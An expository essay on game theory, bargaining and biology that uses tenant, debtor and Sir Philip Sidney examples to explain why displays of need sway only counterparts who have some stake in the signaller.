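# Why displays of distress win concessions only from those with a stake in the signaller

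## What a distress signal is and what it asks of the other side

A distress signal is a display of need, suffering or hardship, true or false, that could lead another party to give something up. A crying infant sends one, and so does a debtor who writes to the bank about an illness in the family. Game theorists, biologists, psychologists and lawyers have all studied when such displays work, which depends largely on who receives them.

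Suppose a tenant who has lost her job and fallen a month behind on the rent explains what happened and asks for six more weeks. Her landlord might be her uncle, a stranger who owns three flats, or a publicly traded company, or she might be dealing with a computer program that such a company uses to handle arrears. Her words and her hardship can be the same in all four cases, but the other side's stake in whether she recovers financially differs. Her uncle would care what happened to her. The stranger might care a little, and would also have an empty flat to fill if she left. The company's managers will probably never meet her. The program has the objective its operator gave it, and if that is to collect rent, her job loss matters only as evidence of whether she will pay.

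The same tenancy illustrates most of the vocabulary. The tenant is the signaller, the party that displays the need. The landlord is the counterpart, who sees the display and decides whether to concede. A concession is anything the counterpart gives up that it would have kept without the display, such as the six weeks or a late fee. A payoff is how much a party values an outcome, so the uncle's payoff can include his niece's relief as well as his rent. The outside option is what a party gets without an agreement, which for the landlord is an eviction, a vacancy and then a new tenant. When a manager or a program bargains for a company, the company is the principal, the party whose money is at risk.

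The concern weight, w, is how much the counterpart values one unit of the signaller's welfare relative to one unit of its own. (Biologists use genetic relatedness, r, in the same role.) Suppose waiting six weeks costs a landlord $900 and spares his tenant a harm she would pay $3,000 to avoid. A landlord with no other reason to wait will do so if w × 3,000 exceeds 900, which means w must be above 0.3. If she then shows him that eviction would hurt her twice as much, the threshold drops to 0.15, and a landlord with a weight of 0.2 will now wait. A self-interested maximiser is a counterpart with w = 0 that picks whatever action gives it the highest expected payoff. Doubling her harm doesn't affect its decision because it gives her harm zero weight.

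Her plea on its own is usually cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". She could say that she lost her job whether or not she had. A costly signal uses up something the sender values. For example, she might sell her car and bring the landlord the proceeds, which a tenant with money in the bank would be slower to do. A dismissal letter differs from both because she gives up almost nothing by showing it, yet the landlord can check it with the employer.

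### Belief and motive

A tenant's plea can fail because the landlord does not believe it, or because he believes it and would still rather evict. People often confuse the two, and then assume that someone whose plea fails needs a more convincing story.

Both cases appear in *How Landlords of Small Rental Properties Decide Who Gets Housed* (Decker, 2021), which draws on telephone interviews with 161 American owners. One, who had two condominium units near Tampa, said of some earlier tenants that "they gave me a sob story and I believed them", and put her loss at two months' rent. She thought her mistake was believing them. An owner of 120 units in North Carolina had stopped ringing tenants to warn them that a late fee was coming. Now, if July's rent is missing, he is in court on 23 July. His response, as he describes it, does not depend on whether the tenant's reasons are true.

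The theory of cheap talk is mostly about belief. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she is happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can take her word. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the claim carries no information. Likewise, if a tenant would like six free weeks whether or not she is broke, her saying she is broke carries no information. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. When the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, cheap talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own). Models of honest signalling cover the ways round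 this.

In the same example, the firm earns 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Its payoff depends on her ability, so a believable message about that ability can change which job it offers. If the firm instead earned 1 from the demanding job and 3 from the undemanding one regardless of who filled it, it would offer Sally the undemanding job even if she proved her ability. The original example therefore assumes a listener who has a reason to care about the hidden fact. A landlord may have no such reason, so the puzzle of distress signals is mainly about what motive the listener has to respond.

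David Hume makes an early version of this point in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he writes that truths that are indifferent to us and "beget no desire or aversion" cannot influence what we do. He presents this as one side's argument in a dispute over whether morality comes from reason or from feeling, and he suspects that both sides are partly right. The tenant's case depends only on the narrower claim that learning a true fact about her does not by itself give her landlord a reason to wait.

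### How need can come to matter

There are six main routes by which a signaller's need can enter a counterpart's reckoning.

- Altruism: the counterpart already values the signaller's welfare, as the uncle does, so her loss is partly his.
- Empathy: seeing or hearing the distress stirs a feeling in the counterpart that makes him want to relieve it.
- Reputation: other people will hear of a refusal, and the counterpart needs their custom, trust or good opinion.
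- Norms: the counterpart holds to a shared rule about how one treats people in trouble, and would feel guilt or meet disapproval for breaking it.
- Legal duty: a statute, contract or court order attaches a penalty to refusing.
- Practical interest: the signaller's condition affects what the counterpart can get from her, as when a tenant who recovers will pay her arrears.

Altruism and empathy both look like kindness, but altruism, as meant here, is a value a person already holds before seeing the display, while empathy is a feeling the display arouses. An altruistic landlord learns from the display only how bad things are, so a two-line text message should work as well as tears at the door, provided he believes both. Empathy also depends on how the plea is made, and a landlord can avoid feeling it by not answering the door. A company that handles arrears through an online form gives its managers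 few occasions for empathy, whatever they are like as people.

Practical interest is the least sentimental of the six, and it matters a lot in rental housing. Balzarini and Boyd, in *Working With Them* (2020), interviewed 71 landlords and property managers in Philadelphia, most of them small operators, and found that nearly all had tried to keep tenants who fell behind. One landlord, Martin, had a tenant who had lost his job, much like the one above. Martin skipped the annual rent increase, dropped the late fees and took what the tenant could pay for about six months. But he also told him, "I can't be your rich uncle Henry. This is a business for me." Another, Samuel, said that making a tenant's life less stressful would benefit the landlord too, and worried that this made him sound manipulative. A third said she listened because she was compassionate, then immediately asked for the tenant's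 plan to pay her. It is hard to tell from interviews like these how much the landlords were motivated by concern and how much by cash flow, and they probably could not say exactly themselves.

Rent records show how lenient a landlord might be without any concern for the tenant. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) studies payment records from American rental markets where evictions are frequent. According to *Regulating evictions*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, half of the tenants missed rent at some point, landlords usually let two or three months of arrears build up before filing for eviction, and 39 percent of first-time defaulters eventually paid everything back. Oswald's slides on the study, *Discussing* (2026), put the estimated cost of an eviction to the landlord at about $2,000 and explain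 the delay by the value of waiting to learn more.

A rough calculation shows why waiting can save the landlord money. Suppose the rent is $1,000 a month, an eviction costs $2,000, and the tenant has a chance p of paying again if the landlord waits one month. Ignoring existing arrears, evicting now costs $2,000. Waiting costs nothing if she recovers and $3,000 if she does not, so its expected cost is $3,000 × (1 − p). A landlord with w = 0 therefore waits whenever p is above one third.

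This landlord responds to the tenant's prospects of paying, not to her suffering. If she says that she was laid off but starts a new job on the first of the month, p goes up and she gets more time. If she says that she is seriously ill and cannot work, p goes down. The second story describes greater need and would lead an altruist to give more, but it makes the self-interested landlord quicker to file for eviction. A tenant who pleads as movingly as she can with a landlord who is only estimating her odds of paying may lose her home as a result.

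The size of the landlord also matters, though it is less clear what size is a proxy for. In *The Social and Institutional Contexts Underlying Landlords’ Eviction Practices*, Henry Gomory found in fifteen years of Boston records that large landlords filed evictions at two to three times the rate of small ones, and that tenant characteristics did not explain the gap. Planetizen's *How Ownership Structure Impacts Eviction Rates* reports that when a large owner bought a building, filings there quadrupled in the year of the sale, and that small landlords had more room for informal decisions. In Decker's survey, among owners whose tenants had missed rent, each doubling of the portfolio went with nearly double the odds of starting an eviction. But only about 2 percent of the owners he wrote to responded, and the survey left out the big institutional investors, so it is little evidence about the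 listed company.

These gaps between small and large landlords can't be read as a measure of concern because, as Decker points out, an owner of one or two units also loses relatively more from a vacancy and gains nothing from having a standard procedure. Individual landlords also don't always fit the pattern. A retired businessman in Ohio with a house and a duplex posted a three-day notice as soon as rent was late, while an owner of more than 300 units around Chicago would take a chance on a tenant with a good history who had lost a week's wages to illness.

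A company that has no feelings about its tenants can still be influenced by concern for its reputation. Refusing a tenant harms the company only if somebody else finds out and objects. WGBH's *Large corporate landlords are responsible for nearly half of all Boston evictions* (2020) covered a study whose researchers publicly identified ten large corporate landlords. Tim Reardon, of the regional planning council behind the work, said that naming those responsible would let others target "interventions and outreach". The publicity may or may not have changed any landlord's conduct.

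### Smith's beggar and Hume's powerless creatures

The idea that need alone is a poor bargaining tool dates back at least to Adam Smith's *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith observes that a puppy fawns on its mother, and a spaniel tries to catch its master's eye at dinner, because animals do not trade and can get what they want from others only by winning their favour. People sometimes do the same, but a person in a civilised society needs help from great multitudes, and a whole life is barely long enough to make a few friends. So when we want our dinner from the butcher or the baker, we appeal to their self-love and "never talk to them of our own necessities but of ...".

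Smith treats the beggar as an exception. Charity supplies the beggar's whole subsistence, but it cannot supply each thing as he comes to need it. If someone gives him an old coat, he swaps it for one that fits, or for lodging or food, so even he meets most of his day-to-day wants by exchange. Smith claims that few people will ever care for any one of us, but he does not deny that those few exist. He would presumably advise the tenant to ask her uncle for help first, and to talk to anyone else about the cost of an empty flat.

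Hume's *Enquiry* imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who have nothing to trade and are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could hold no property against us, because for Hume the rules of justice exist only where they are useful to the people who keep them. The creatures would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and their only protection would be "our compassion and kindness".

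Hume has ruled out practical interest, legal duty and any norm of justice as reasons to concede, leaving altruism and empathy. The tenant's position is different because a tenant can retaliate. Landlords in Balzarini and Boyd's study talked repeatedly about tenants who wrecked a property after a hostile eviction, and some offered gentler terms for that reason. One gave up $3,100 in back rent to get a tenant out peacefully, and said she hoped the tenant would not destroy the house. The prospect of the tenant's resentment won a concession that pity might not have.

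Hume's own examples are mixed on how much protection compassion alone gives. He thinks animals are plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures. Men in many nations had shut women out from all property, but he thought women could usually win back a share of rights through charm and social skill. He writes that Europeans only imagined themselves so absolutely superior to the people he calls "barbarous Indians", yet this belief led them to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in their treatment of them.

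## Why a purely self-interested maximiser ignores displayed need

Some landlords evict whether or not they believe the tenant's story. A short proof shows that any counterpart with no stake in the signaller will likewise act the same whether or not it believes the display of distress.

Suppose a counterpart must either concede or refuse. It does not know how needy the signaller is, so it assigns a probability to each possible level of need, and revises these probabilities if the signaller pleads, weeps or sends documents. It then averages each action's payoff over the levels of need, weighted by the revised probabilities, and takes the action with the higher average. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) includes this last step among the conditions that define an equilibrium.

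Now suppose that the counterpart's payoff is −10 if it concedes and 0 if it refuses, however needy the signaller is. The expected payoffs are then also −10 and 0, whatever the counterpart believes about the signaller's need, so it always refuses. A display can work only by changing that belief, and here the belief doesn't affect the choice. This is true even when the display is sincere and hard to produce, because a hospital record or a month-long hunger strike leaves both payoffs unchanged.

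The conclusion also holds under a weaker assumption. A landlord might find his tenant's misery depressing and lose 3 whatever he does about it, so that his payoff is −13 if he concedes and −3 if he refuses. He still refuses, because the gap is still 10. The tenant's need can even change the size of the gap, as long as refusing still leaves him better off. A plea can sway a self-interested counterpart only when the two payoffs are exactly equal, because he then loses nothing by letting it decide.

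Costly signals have the same problem. In the standard example, which Sobel credits to Michael Spence, an able worker gets an education that a less able one would find too hard, and employers pay her more. If they paid everyone the same wage, she would have no reason to get the degree. Likewise, a tenant has no reason to make sacrifices to impress a maximising landlord. If she sells her car and gives him the money, he may well wait, but he would be responding to the payment rather than to her sacrifice.

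A purely self-interested maximiser would not even make an effort to learn whether the need is real. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* (artint.info) defines the value of information as the extra expected payoff from having it before deciding. In its example, the decision whether to take an umbrella is worth 77 with a forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather, so replacing the forecast with certainty is worth 14. If the same decision is best whatever the facts are, the information is worth zero. The maximiser would therefore leave a hardship letter unopened if opening it took any effort. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) match each action with the set of beliefs at which it is optimal, and for this maximiser the set for refusing contains every possible belief.

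### The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model

In the classic model of cheap talk, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows some quantity and reports on it to a receiver, who then acts. Both want a higher action when the quantity is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. The receiver therefore wants to know the truth but can't fully trust the sender.

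Suppose a charity officer has applicants whose need runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. She wants each grant to equal the applicant's need, and each applicant wants 0.1 more than that. For both, the loss from a grant that differs from what they want is proportional to the square of the difference. If she took claims at face value, applicants would overstate their need by 0.1, and if she subtracted 0.1 from every claim, they would overstate it by 0.2. Suppose instead that she accepts only two claims, "modest" need and "serious" need, and grants 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. An applicant with a need of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Anyone less needy prefers the small grant and anyone needier prefers the large one, so applicants honestly report which side of 0.3 they are on. The officer has no reason to change the grants, because each equals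 the average need of the people who ask for it.

For applicants' talk to distinguish three grades of need, their bias would have to be below 1/12. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the officer learns nothing from what they say. Sobel and Crawford prove that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only a range, and that under some further assumptions talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects false statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

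The charity officer's ideal grant rises one for one with need, while a maximiser's is zero at every level of need. The maximiser's applicants would get nothing even if they were all perfectly honest or could prove exactly how much they needed.

When the listener does have a use for the facts, a small difference between senders can make talk credible. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models senders who all want more cooperation from the listener, and finds that their messages become partly informative if they are harder for some types of sender to send than for others, however small the difference.

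### Adding reasons to concede

Farrell and Rabin give an example of talk that fails even if the listener believes it. Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint enterprise. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Suppose Susan promises to work hard. Roberto does better by slacking whether or not he believes her, since he expects 8 instead of 7 if he does and 6 instead of 5 if he doesn't. Yet Farrell and Rabin note that people who play such games for moderate stakes behave as if mutual cooperation had a psychological payoff of its own, and a payoff like that can make talk matter.

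The counterpart's gain from conceding, compared with refusing, can include several such payoffs:

gain = − cost of conceding + (w × signaller's benefit) + disapproval avoided + guilt avoided + expected penalty avoided + practical interest

The counterpart concedes if the total is positive. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, use a simpler version in which a person's utility is wealth plus a moral payoff, which depends on the harm an action does to others, the norms and laws against it, and how closely other people are watching. They put norms and laws in a single variable, but separating them is better here because a company can be fined even though it can't feel guilt.

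Suppose 30 percent of signallers are needy, and conceding lowers the counterpart's payoff by 10 while raising the signaller's by 40 if the signaller is needy and by 5 if not. The counterpart's only reason to concede is altruism, and w is the weight it gives to the signaller's gain. If it fully believes a plea, it concedes when 40w is more than 10, which means w above 0.25. If it has heard no plea, the signaller's expected gain is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5, and it concedes when w is above 10/15.5, or about 0.65. A believed plea therefore changes the decision only of counterparts with w between 0.25 and about 0.65. Those with a lower w refuse even when convinced, and those with a higher w would have conceded anyway.

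Within the range, a less concerned counterpart needs more convincing:

| Concern weight (w) | How likely need must be before it concedes | What a plea can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No probability is high enough | Nothing |
| 0.2 | No probability is high enough | Nothing |
| 0.3 | Above 81% | A concession, if she comes close to proving her need |
| 0.4 | Above 57% | A concession, if she is fairly convincing |
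| 0.6 | Above 33% | A concession, on slight evidence |
| 0.7 | Above 27% | Nothing extra, since 30% is already enough |

A counterpart with a weight of 0.7 gives unasked only if silence is no evidence about need. If needy people nearly always plead, someone who keeps quiet is probably not needy, and the counterpart will give her nothing. Anyone with a weight below 2 would refuse a signaller who was clearly not needy. People who are not in need therefore do best where asking isn't customary.

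Even a very small weight, unlike a weight of zero, can lead a counterpart to concede if the emergency is bad enough. A counterpart with w = 0.05 concedes once the benefit to the signaller is more than 200, and one with w = 0.01 concedes once it is more than 1,000.

A counterpart with a weight of zero concedes only if the other terms cover the cost of 10. If refusing a public plea would lose it 12 in business, it concedes and ends up 2 better off than if it had refused, whether the concession is worth 40 or 5 to the signaller. A false plea that the audience believes therefore works as well as a true one, even if the counterpart knows it is false.

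The proof at the start does not cover this case, because the plea changes the payoffs as well as the belief. Sobel counts a message as cheap talk only if it has no direct effect on either side's payoff. A public plea may not reduce the signaller's own payoff, but it fails that test if it reduces the other side's payoff from refusing. The audience must still decide whether to believe the plea, though. If every signaller would plead in public, a plea doesn't change the audience's estimate that 30 percent of signallers are needy, so the audience may not be very indignant about a refusal.

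*Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) models the effect of an audience on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The divider cares about his own share, about fairness, and about how fair the audience thinks he is. The audience judges him by what he gives, so he may give more to look fairer. In a variant of the game, chance sometimes sets the amount, and the recipient can't tell when it has. The model predicts that some dividers will then give exactly what chance would have given, so that chance gets the blame, and subjects in the experiment did this. A company might avoid blame in a similar way by having its staff say that the system does not allow extensions.

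Guilt can depend on the wording of a plea as well as on the facts. Levitt and List mention panhandlers who draw attention to physical deformities, or carry placards claiming to be veterans, to get more sympathy. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc) reviews a growing body of research in which people react to the language that describes an action, especially when that language raises moral concerns. If the norm makes a person feel guilty about turning away anyone who asks, a false plea works as well as a true one, but if he feels guilty only about turning away people he thinks are in need, a liar has to deceive him first.

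A legal penalty can make a maximiser concede even when it has no conscience and no audience. If the penalty for refusing is 30 and the authorities enforce it with probability 0.4, the expected penalty is 12, which is more than the 10 the maximiser loses by conceding. Any probability above one third would be enough, but the actual rate of enforcement would have to come from legal records.

It also matters whom the duty protects. If it protects every applicant, the maximiser concedes to all of them and a plea makes no difference. If it protects only the needy, the expected penalty is 12 multiplied by the chance that this signaller is needy. Before she shows any distress, that penalty is 3.6, so the maximiser refuses. It concedes once her display raises the chance above 83 percent. It might examine her need carefully, but only to estimate its own liability.

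Weak reasons can also add up. A counterpart with w = 0.1 values a needy signaller's relief at 4, which is not enough to make it concede. If refusing would also bring it 4 in disapproval and 3 in expected penalties, the total is 11 and it concedes. These terms may not grow at the same rate as the stakes rise. If the cost of conceding and the benefit to the signaller were both ten times as large, the altruistic thresholds would stay at 0.25 and 0.65, but avoiding a loss of 12 in custom would no longer justify a cost of 100. Levitt and List expect wealth to become more important relative to fairness as stakes rise, though they cite Ledyard's model of voluntary contributions, in which the stakes make no difference.

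### When need affects the counterpart's own interest

Practical interest, the last term in the sum, can give a maximiser its own reason to find out how needy the signaller is.

Suppose a debtor who owes 100 offers to settle for 15. Suing her would net the creditor 80 if she has money and 5 if she is poor, so the creditor accepts if it is sure that she is poor. If p is the chance that she is poor, suing nets 80 − 75p on average, which is less than 15 only when p is above about 0.87. Any debtor would like to settle for 15, so the creditor will want proof that she is poor.

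Proof can work very well when the listener has a use for it. Sobel describes a result from Grossman and Milgrom in which people voluntarily reveal verifiable facts. Suppose suing would net the creditor 5, 40 or 80, depending on the debtor, and every debtor can prove which kind she is. The poorest do so at once, so the creditor takes silence to mean 40 or 80. Those worth 40 then come forward too, and anyone still silent must be one of the richest.

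Debtors find it hard to prove that they are poor. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who can show that she plays at least as well as she has just played, but can't show that she plays no better, because she might have played badly on purpose. Similarly, a debtor can show that she has $50,000 by producing the account it is in, but she can't use an empty account to show that she has no other account.

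A buyer may help a struggling supplier for a similar reason. Suppose a parts maker asks a car company to pay early, which would cost the company 10, while replacing the parts maker would cost it 50. If early payment would prevent a collapse, the company should agree when it thinks a collapse is otherwise more than 20 percent likely. Greater distress does not always bring more help, because the company gains nothing by paying early to a supplier that would survive anyway or to one that is past saving. If the company could replace the supplier for 8, it would refuse in every case.

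A negotiator who looks disappointed may be about to leave. Suppose the deal is worth 30 to the counterpart. Adding 10 to the offer is worthwhile if it would prevent a walkout that is more than one third likely. Anyone can look disappointed, so in theory the counterpart should be sceptical. Experiments on disappointment test how people respond in practice. But bargainers may be more honest than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite a study by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which bargainers who could talk captured more of the gains from trade than is theoretically possible. They take this to suggest that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

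### When showing need makes the terms worse

A maximiser that learns something useful from a display of need may use that information against the signaller. Suppose a seller has an item that costs it 40. Three quarters of buyers value the item at 60, and one quarter, who need it badly, value it at 100. If the seller charges everyone 60, they all buy and it makes 20 per buyer. If it charges everyone 100, only the desperate buyers pay, and it makes an average of 15 per buyer, so it charges 60. But if a desperate buyer proves how badly she needs the item, the seller can charge her 100, and she loses the 40 she would have gained by keeping quiet.

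The seller doesn't need proof that she is desperate, either, because charging 100 becomes the better choice once it thinks the chance is above one third. It also has little reason to doubt her, since no buyer would gain by pretending to be desperate. eBay bargaining records offer one way to check whether real sellers behave like this.

Need in this example means urgency, which lets the seller charge more. Being short of money has the opposite effect, because a buyer who could prove that she had only $60 would pay $60 however much she wanted the item. People in trouble often reveal both. A stranded traveller who says that she must get home tonight and has only $60 left gives the seller a reason to raise the price, but also a reason to keep it within $60.

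Even a fairly kind seller may charge the buyer the full 100. Cutting the price to 60 costs the seller 40 and saves the buyer 40. If a dollar matters equally to both of them, the seller will cut the price out of concern only if it places a weight above 1 on her welfare, which would mean caring more about her money than its own. If a dollar matters four times as much to her, the threshold falls to 0.25. So, all else equal, displays of need should work less well in haggling over money than in asking for help that benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the giver.

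Bargaining theory explains the same danger through outside options, which are what each party would have without a deal. In John Nash's 1950 solution, two self-interested parties dividing money each get their outside option plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose there is 100 to divide, and without a deal the counterpart would have 30 and the signaller 20. The deal adds 50, so the counterpart gets 55 and the signaller gets 45. If she reveals that she would really have nothing without a deal, the deal adds 70 and the split becomes 65 to 35, so her admission costs her 10.

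Need can also make the signaller more cautious. If both sides get nothing without a deal and value every dollar equally, Nash's bargaining solution splits the money equally. If the first few dollars matter most to the signaller, so that she values money by its square root, she gets only a third.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each loses something by waiting. Suppose both count a dollar that arrives one round later as worth 90 cents now, and the counterpart makes the first offer. The signaller gets about 47 out of 100. If she has bills to pay and counts the later dollar as worth only 80 cents, she gets about 29. She accepts less because turning down a poor offer means waiting a round to make her own, and she now loses more by waiting.

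In Rubinstein's model, an alternative that a bargainer can take only by ending the talks affects what she gets only if it is worth more than bargaining would get her. Suppose bargaining would get her 47. If her alternative was worth 30, a threat to leave for it was not credible, so she loses nothing by admitting that it is gone. If it was worth 60, the counterpart had to match it, and the same admission takes her from 60 to 47. Under Nash's formula, by contrast, she loses half of any fall in what she would have without a deal. The formula fits best when that is what she lives on while the dispute continues. A worker on strike therefore has reason to hide that her savings are running out, while a job applicant loses nothing by admitting that her only other offer, a much worse one, has fallen through.

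## When the counterpart cares: models of honest signals of need

A counterpart that gives some weight to the signaller's welfare wants to help those in need, but not everyone who claims to be. A purely self-interested counterpart doesn't face this problem. Biologists have studied it mainly in families, especially among birds, whose chicks beg from parents with a genetic interest in feeding them.

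The simplest model of honest signals of need is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the British biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1991. The story goes that Sidney, an Elizabethan poet and soldier, lay wounded on a battlefield in the Netherlands and gave his water bottle to another wounded man because the man's need was greater. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith admits that this looks absurd to a Darwinian at first, because natural selection will not favour giving water away unless the giver benefits. He therefore makes the other soldier Sidney's brother, so that "Sir Philip Sidney has a stake in the survival of the soldier".

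### The game and a worked case

The donor, the counterpart here, has one bottle of water, which it can't divide. The signaller is needy with probability p and otherwise healthy, and only the signaller knows which. It then either signals or stays silent. The donor sees this choice, then gives the water or keeps it.

A donor that keeps the water survives for certain, and one that gives it away survives with probability U. A signaller that gets the water survives for certain. Without it, a needy signaller dies and a healthy one survives with probability V. Signalling reduces the signaller's payoff by c, whatever the donor does.

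Each player's total payoff is its own survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness (one half for full siblings, or for a parent and child). Here r is the concern weight, w. For a bird, it describes what natural selection favours and need not involve any feeling. The players need not be kin, either. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, point out that a mated pair also have a stake in each other's survival.

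Suppose U is 0.7, V is 0.8 and p is 0.25. The donor then loses 0.3 by giving, while a needy signaller gains 1 and a healthy one gains only 0.2.

If the donor has no stake in the signaller (w = 0), it always keeps the water, since nothing it could learn about the signaller changes its own payoffs. If w is 0.5, a needy signaller's gain is worth 0.5 to the donor, which is more than the 0.3 it loses by giving, and a healthy one's is worth 0.1. The donor therefore wants to give only to the needy. If it can't tell them apart, the average gain of 0.4 is worth 0.2 to the donor, so it keeps the water unless a believable plea convinces it that the signaller is needy.

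But a healthy signaller may be tempted to plead too. The water is worth 0.2 to it, and since it also gives the donor's welfare a weight of 0.5, the harm to the donor counts as a loss of 0.15. It gains 0.05 by lying, so it will stay quiet if signalling harms it by more than that. A needy signaller gains 0.85 from the water, so it will plead if signalling harms it by less than that. If the harm from signalling is between 0.05 and 0.85, only the needy plead and the donor can trust them.

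When w is 0.7 on both sides, signals can stay honest even if pleading carries no penalty. A healthy signaller that lied would gain 0.2 but lose 0.21 through the harm to the donor, so it does better by not lying. Maynard Smith says in the recording that he had not thought of this until he worked through the model, although it then seemed obvious.

Relatedness is usually mutual, but concern between people often isn't. An uncle may care about his niece more than she cares about him. If the donor's weight stays at 0.5 and the signaller's falls to 0, the donor still wants to give to the needy, but a healthy liar now gains the full 0.2 and gives no weight to the donor's loss. The signal cost needed to keep pleas honest rises from 0.05 to 0.2. If the signaller's weight is instead 0.7 and the donor's is 0, every plea is honest, but the donor keeps the water. A plea can therefore be believable because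 the signaller cares about the donor or because the signal is costly enough, but it wins help only if the donor cares about the signaller.

So if a tenant would hate to take advantage of her uncle, and he knows it, she can ask him for six weeks in a text message. With a kind stranger whose losses don't matter to her, she will probably need a costly signal, such as selling her car.

### Does honesty have to be expensive?

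The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s that signals must be costly to be reliable when the two sides' interests conflict. Biologists call this the handicap principle. Lachmann, in *Costly Signalling*, explains it with the peacock's tail. A predator would soon kill a weak male with a huge tail, so peahens can take a huge tail as evidence of strength. Maynard Smith's game applied the principle to relatives, and Johnstone and Grafen extended the game in 1992 to allow any level of need and any strength of signal.

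Bergstrom and Lachmann asked in 1997 whether the players gain from signalling. If 95 percent of signallers are needy in the worked case, with both weights at 0.5, the donor would do well to give to everyone without waiting for a plea. The signaller's average payoff would then be 1.35 and the donor's 1.20. If the donor instead gives only to those who signal, and signalling lowers the signaller's payoff by 0.05, the averages are 1.30 and 1.19. Signalling keeps the donor from wasting water on the healthy 5 percent, but it reduces the payoff of the needy 95 percent, and both sides end up worse off on average.

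Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. A needy signaller that stops pleading looks healthy and gets no water. A donor that starts giving to the silent as well helps only additional healthy signallers, because the needy are still pleading. The burden a signal must impose to stay honest depends on how much a healthy liar would gain, not on how many signallers are healthy, so even a few potential liars can make honest signalling burdensome for everyone.

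The problem is more general in Johnstone and Grafen's version. The donor can instead guess, giving or keeping according to its own condition alone. When relatedness is one half, the average cost of signalling is about 0.063 under Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas, while the information is worth only about 0.036 to the signaller. Both players do better with guesswork whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, as it is between parents and offspring and between full siblings. This result assumes that every level of need is equally likely and has its own signal.

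Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that without the second assumption, honest signals can be free in the same game under very general conditions, and that everyone does better with them than with the alternatives biologists had studied. These signals stay honest by conveying less detail. Lachmann gives the example of chicks that send one signal up to a certain level of hunger and another above it. The charity officer with two sizes of grant got honest answers from her applicants in the same way. A chick just below the line has little to gain from a small exaggeration, because there is no signal for "slightly hungrier".

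*The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* (2003) found, however, that free signals are likely to stay honest only if need varies so much that the least needy would gain much less from extra food than the neediest. In the worked case, with weights of 0.5, a healthy brother who lies for the water gains 0.2 and loses 0.15, so free pleas would not stay honest. If his chance of surviving without the water were 0.9 instead of 0.8, he would gain only 0.1 by lying, and his concern for his brother would be enough to keep him honest.

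When a signal's cost is too low to stop every liar, honest and false pleas can coexist in equilibrium. Suppose the cost is 0.02 in the worked case, with both weights at 0.5. If only the needy pleaded, the donor would answer every plea, and healthy signallers would start to plead. If everyone pleaded, the donor would stop giving, and pleading would be a waste. In the equilibrium between these extremes, all the needy and a third of the healthy plead, so half the pleas are false, and the donor answers 40 percent of all pleas. A healthy signaller then does equally well by pleading or staying silent, and the donor does equally well by giving or keeping.

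Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman drew attention to this mixed outcome, which game theorists call a hybrid equilibrium. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated how easily evolution would reach it. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honesty was stable, started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, and let strategies spread when they did better than average. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting mixture led to costly honesty. Evolution reached the hybrid outcome much more easily in the games that allowed it. Kane and Zollman concluded that when signallers could choose between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one, partial honesty would evolve far more often than costly honesty or silence.

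These simulations can't show what happens in a particular species, since nobody knows whether real costs and benefits are spread evenly over the range the program used. But they do give reason not to assume that animals must have arrived at an arrangement because it is stable. Huttegger and Zollman criticize this assumption at length in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, using the Sir Philip Sidney game as one of their two main cases.

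The most direct objection to the handicap principle is that only liars need to face a large loss from signalling. In Maynard Smith's game, a plea imposes the same loss on the needy and the healthy, so honest signallers must lose as much as it takes to deter liars. But in the worked case with weights of 0.5, a plea would still be honest if the needy lost nothing and the healthy lost 0.06. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed equilibria of this kind for two standard models and concluded that honest signallers can lose nothing even when interests conflict. Lachmann's everyday example is a witness in court, who loses nothing by telling the truth and may be heavily punished for lying. The tenant's dismissal letter works in the same way, since forging one could get her into serious trouble. Some bargaining experiments also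 test whether people punish faked emotion.

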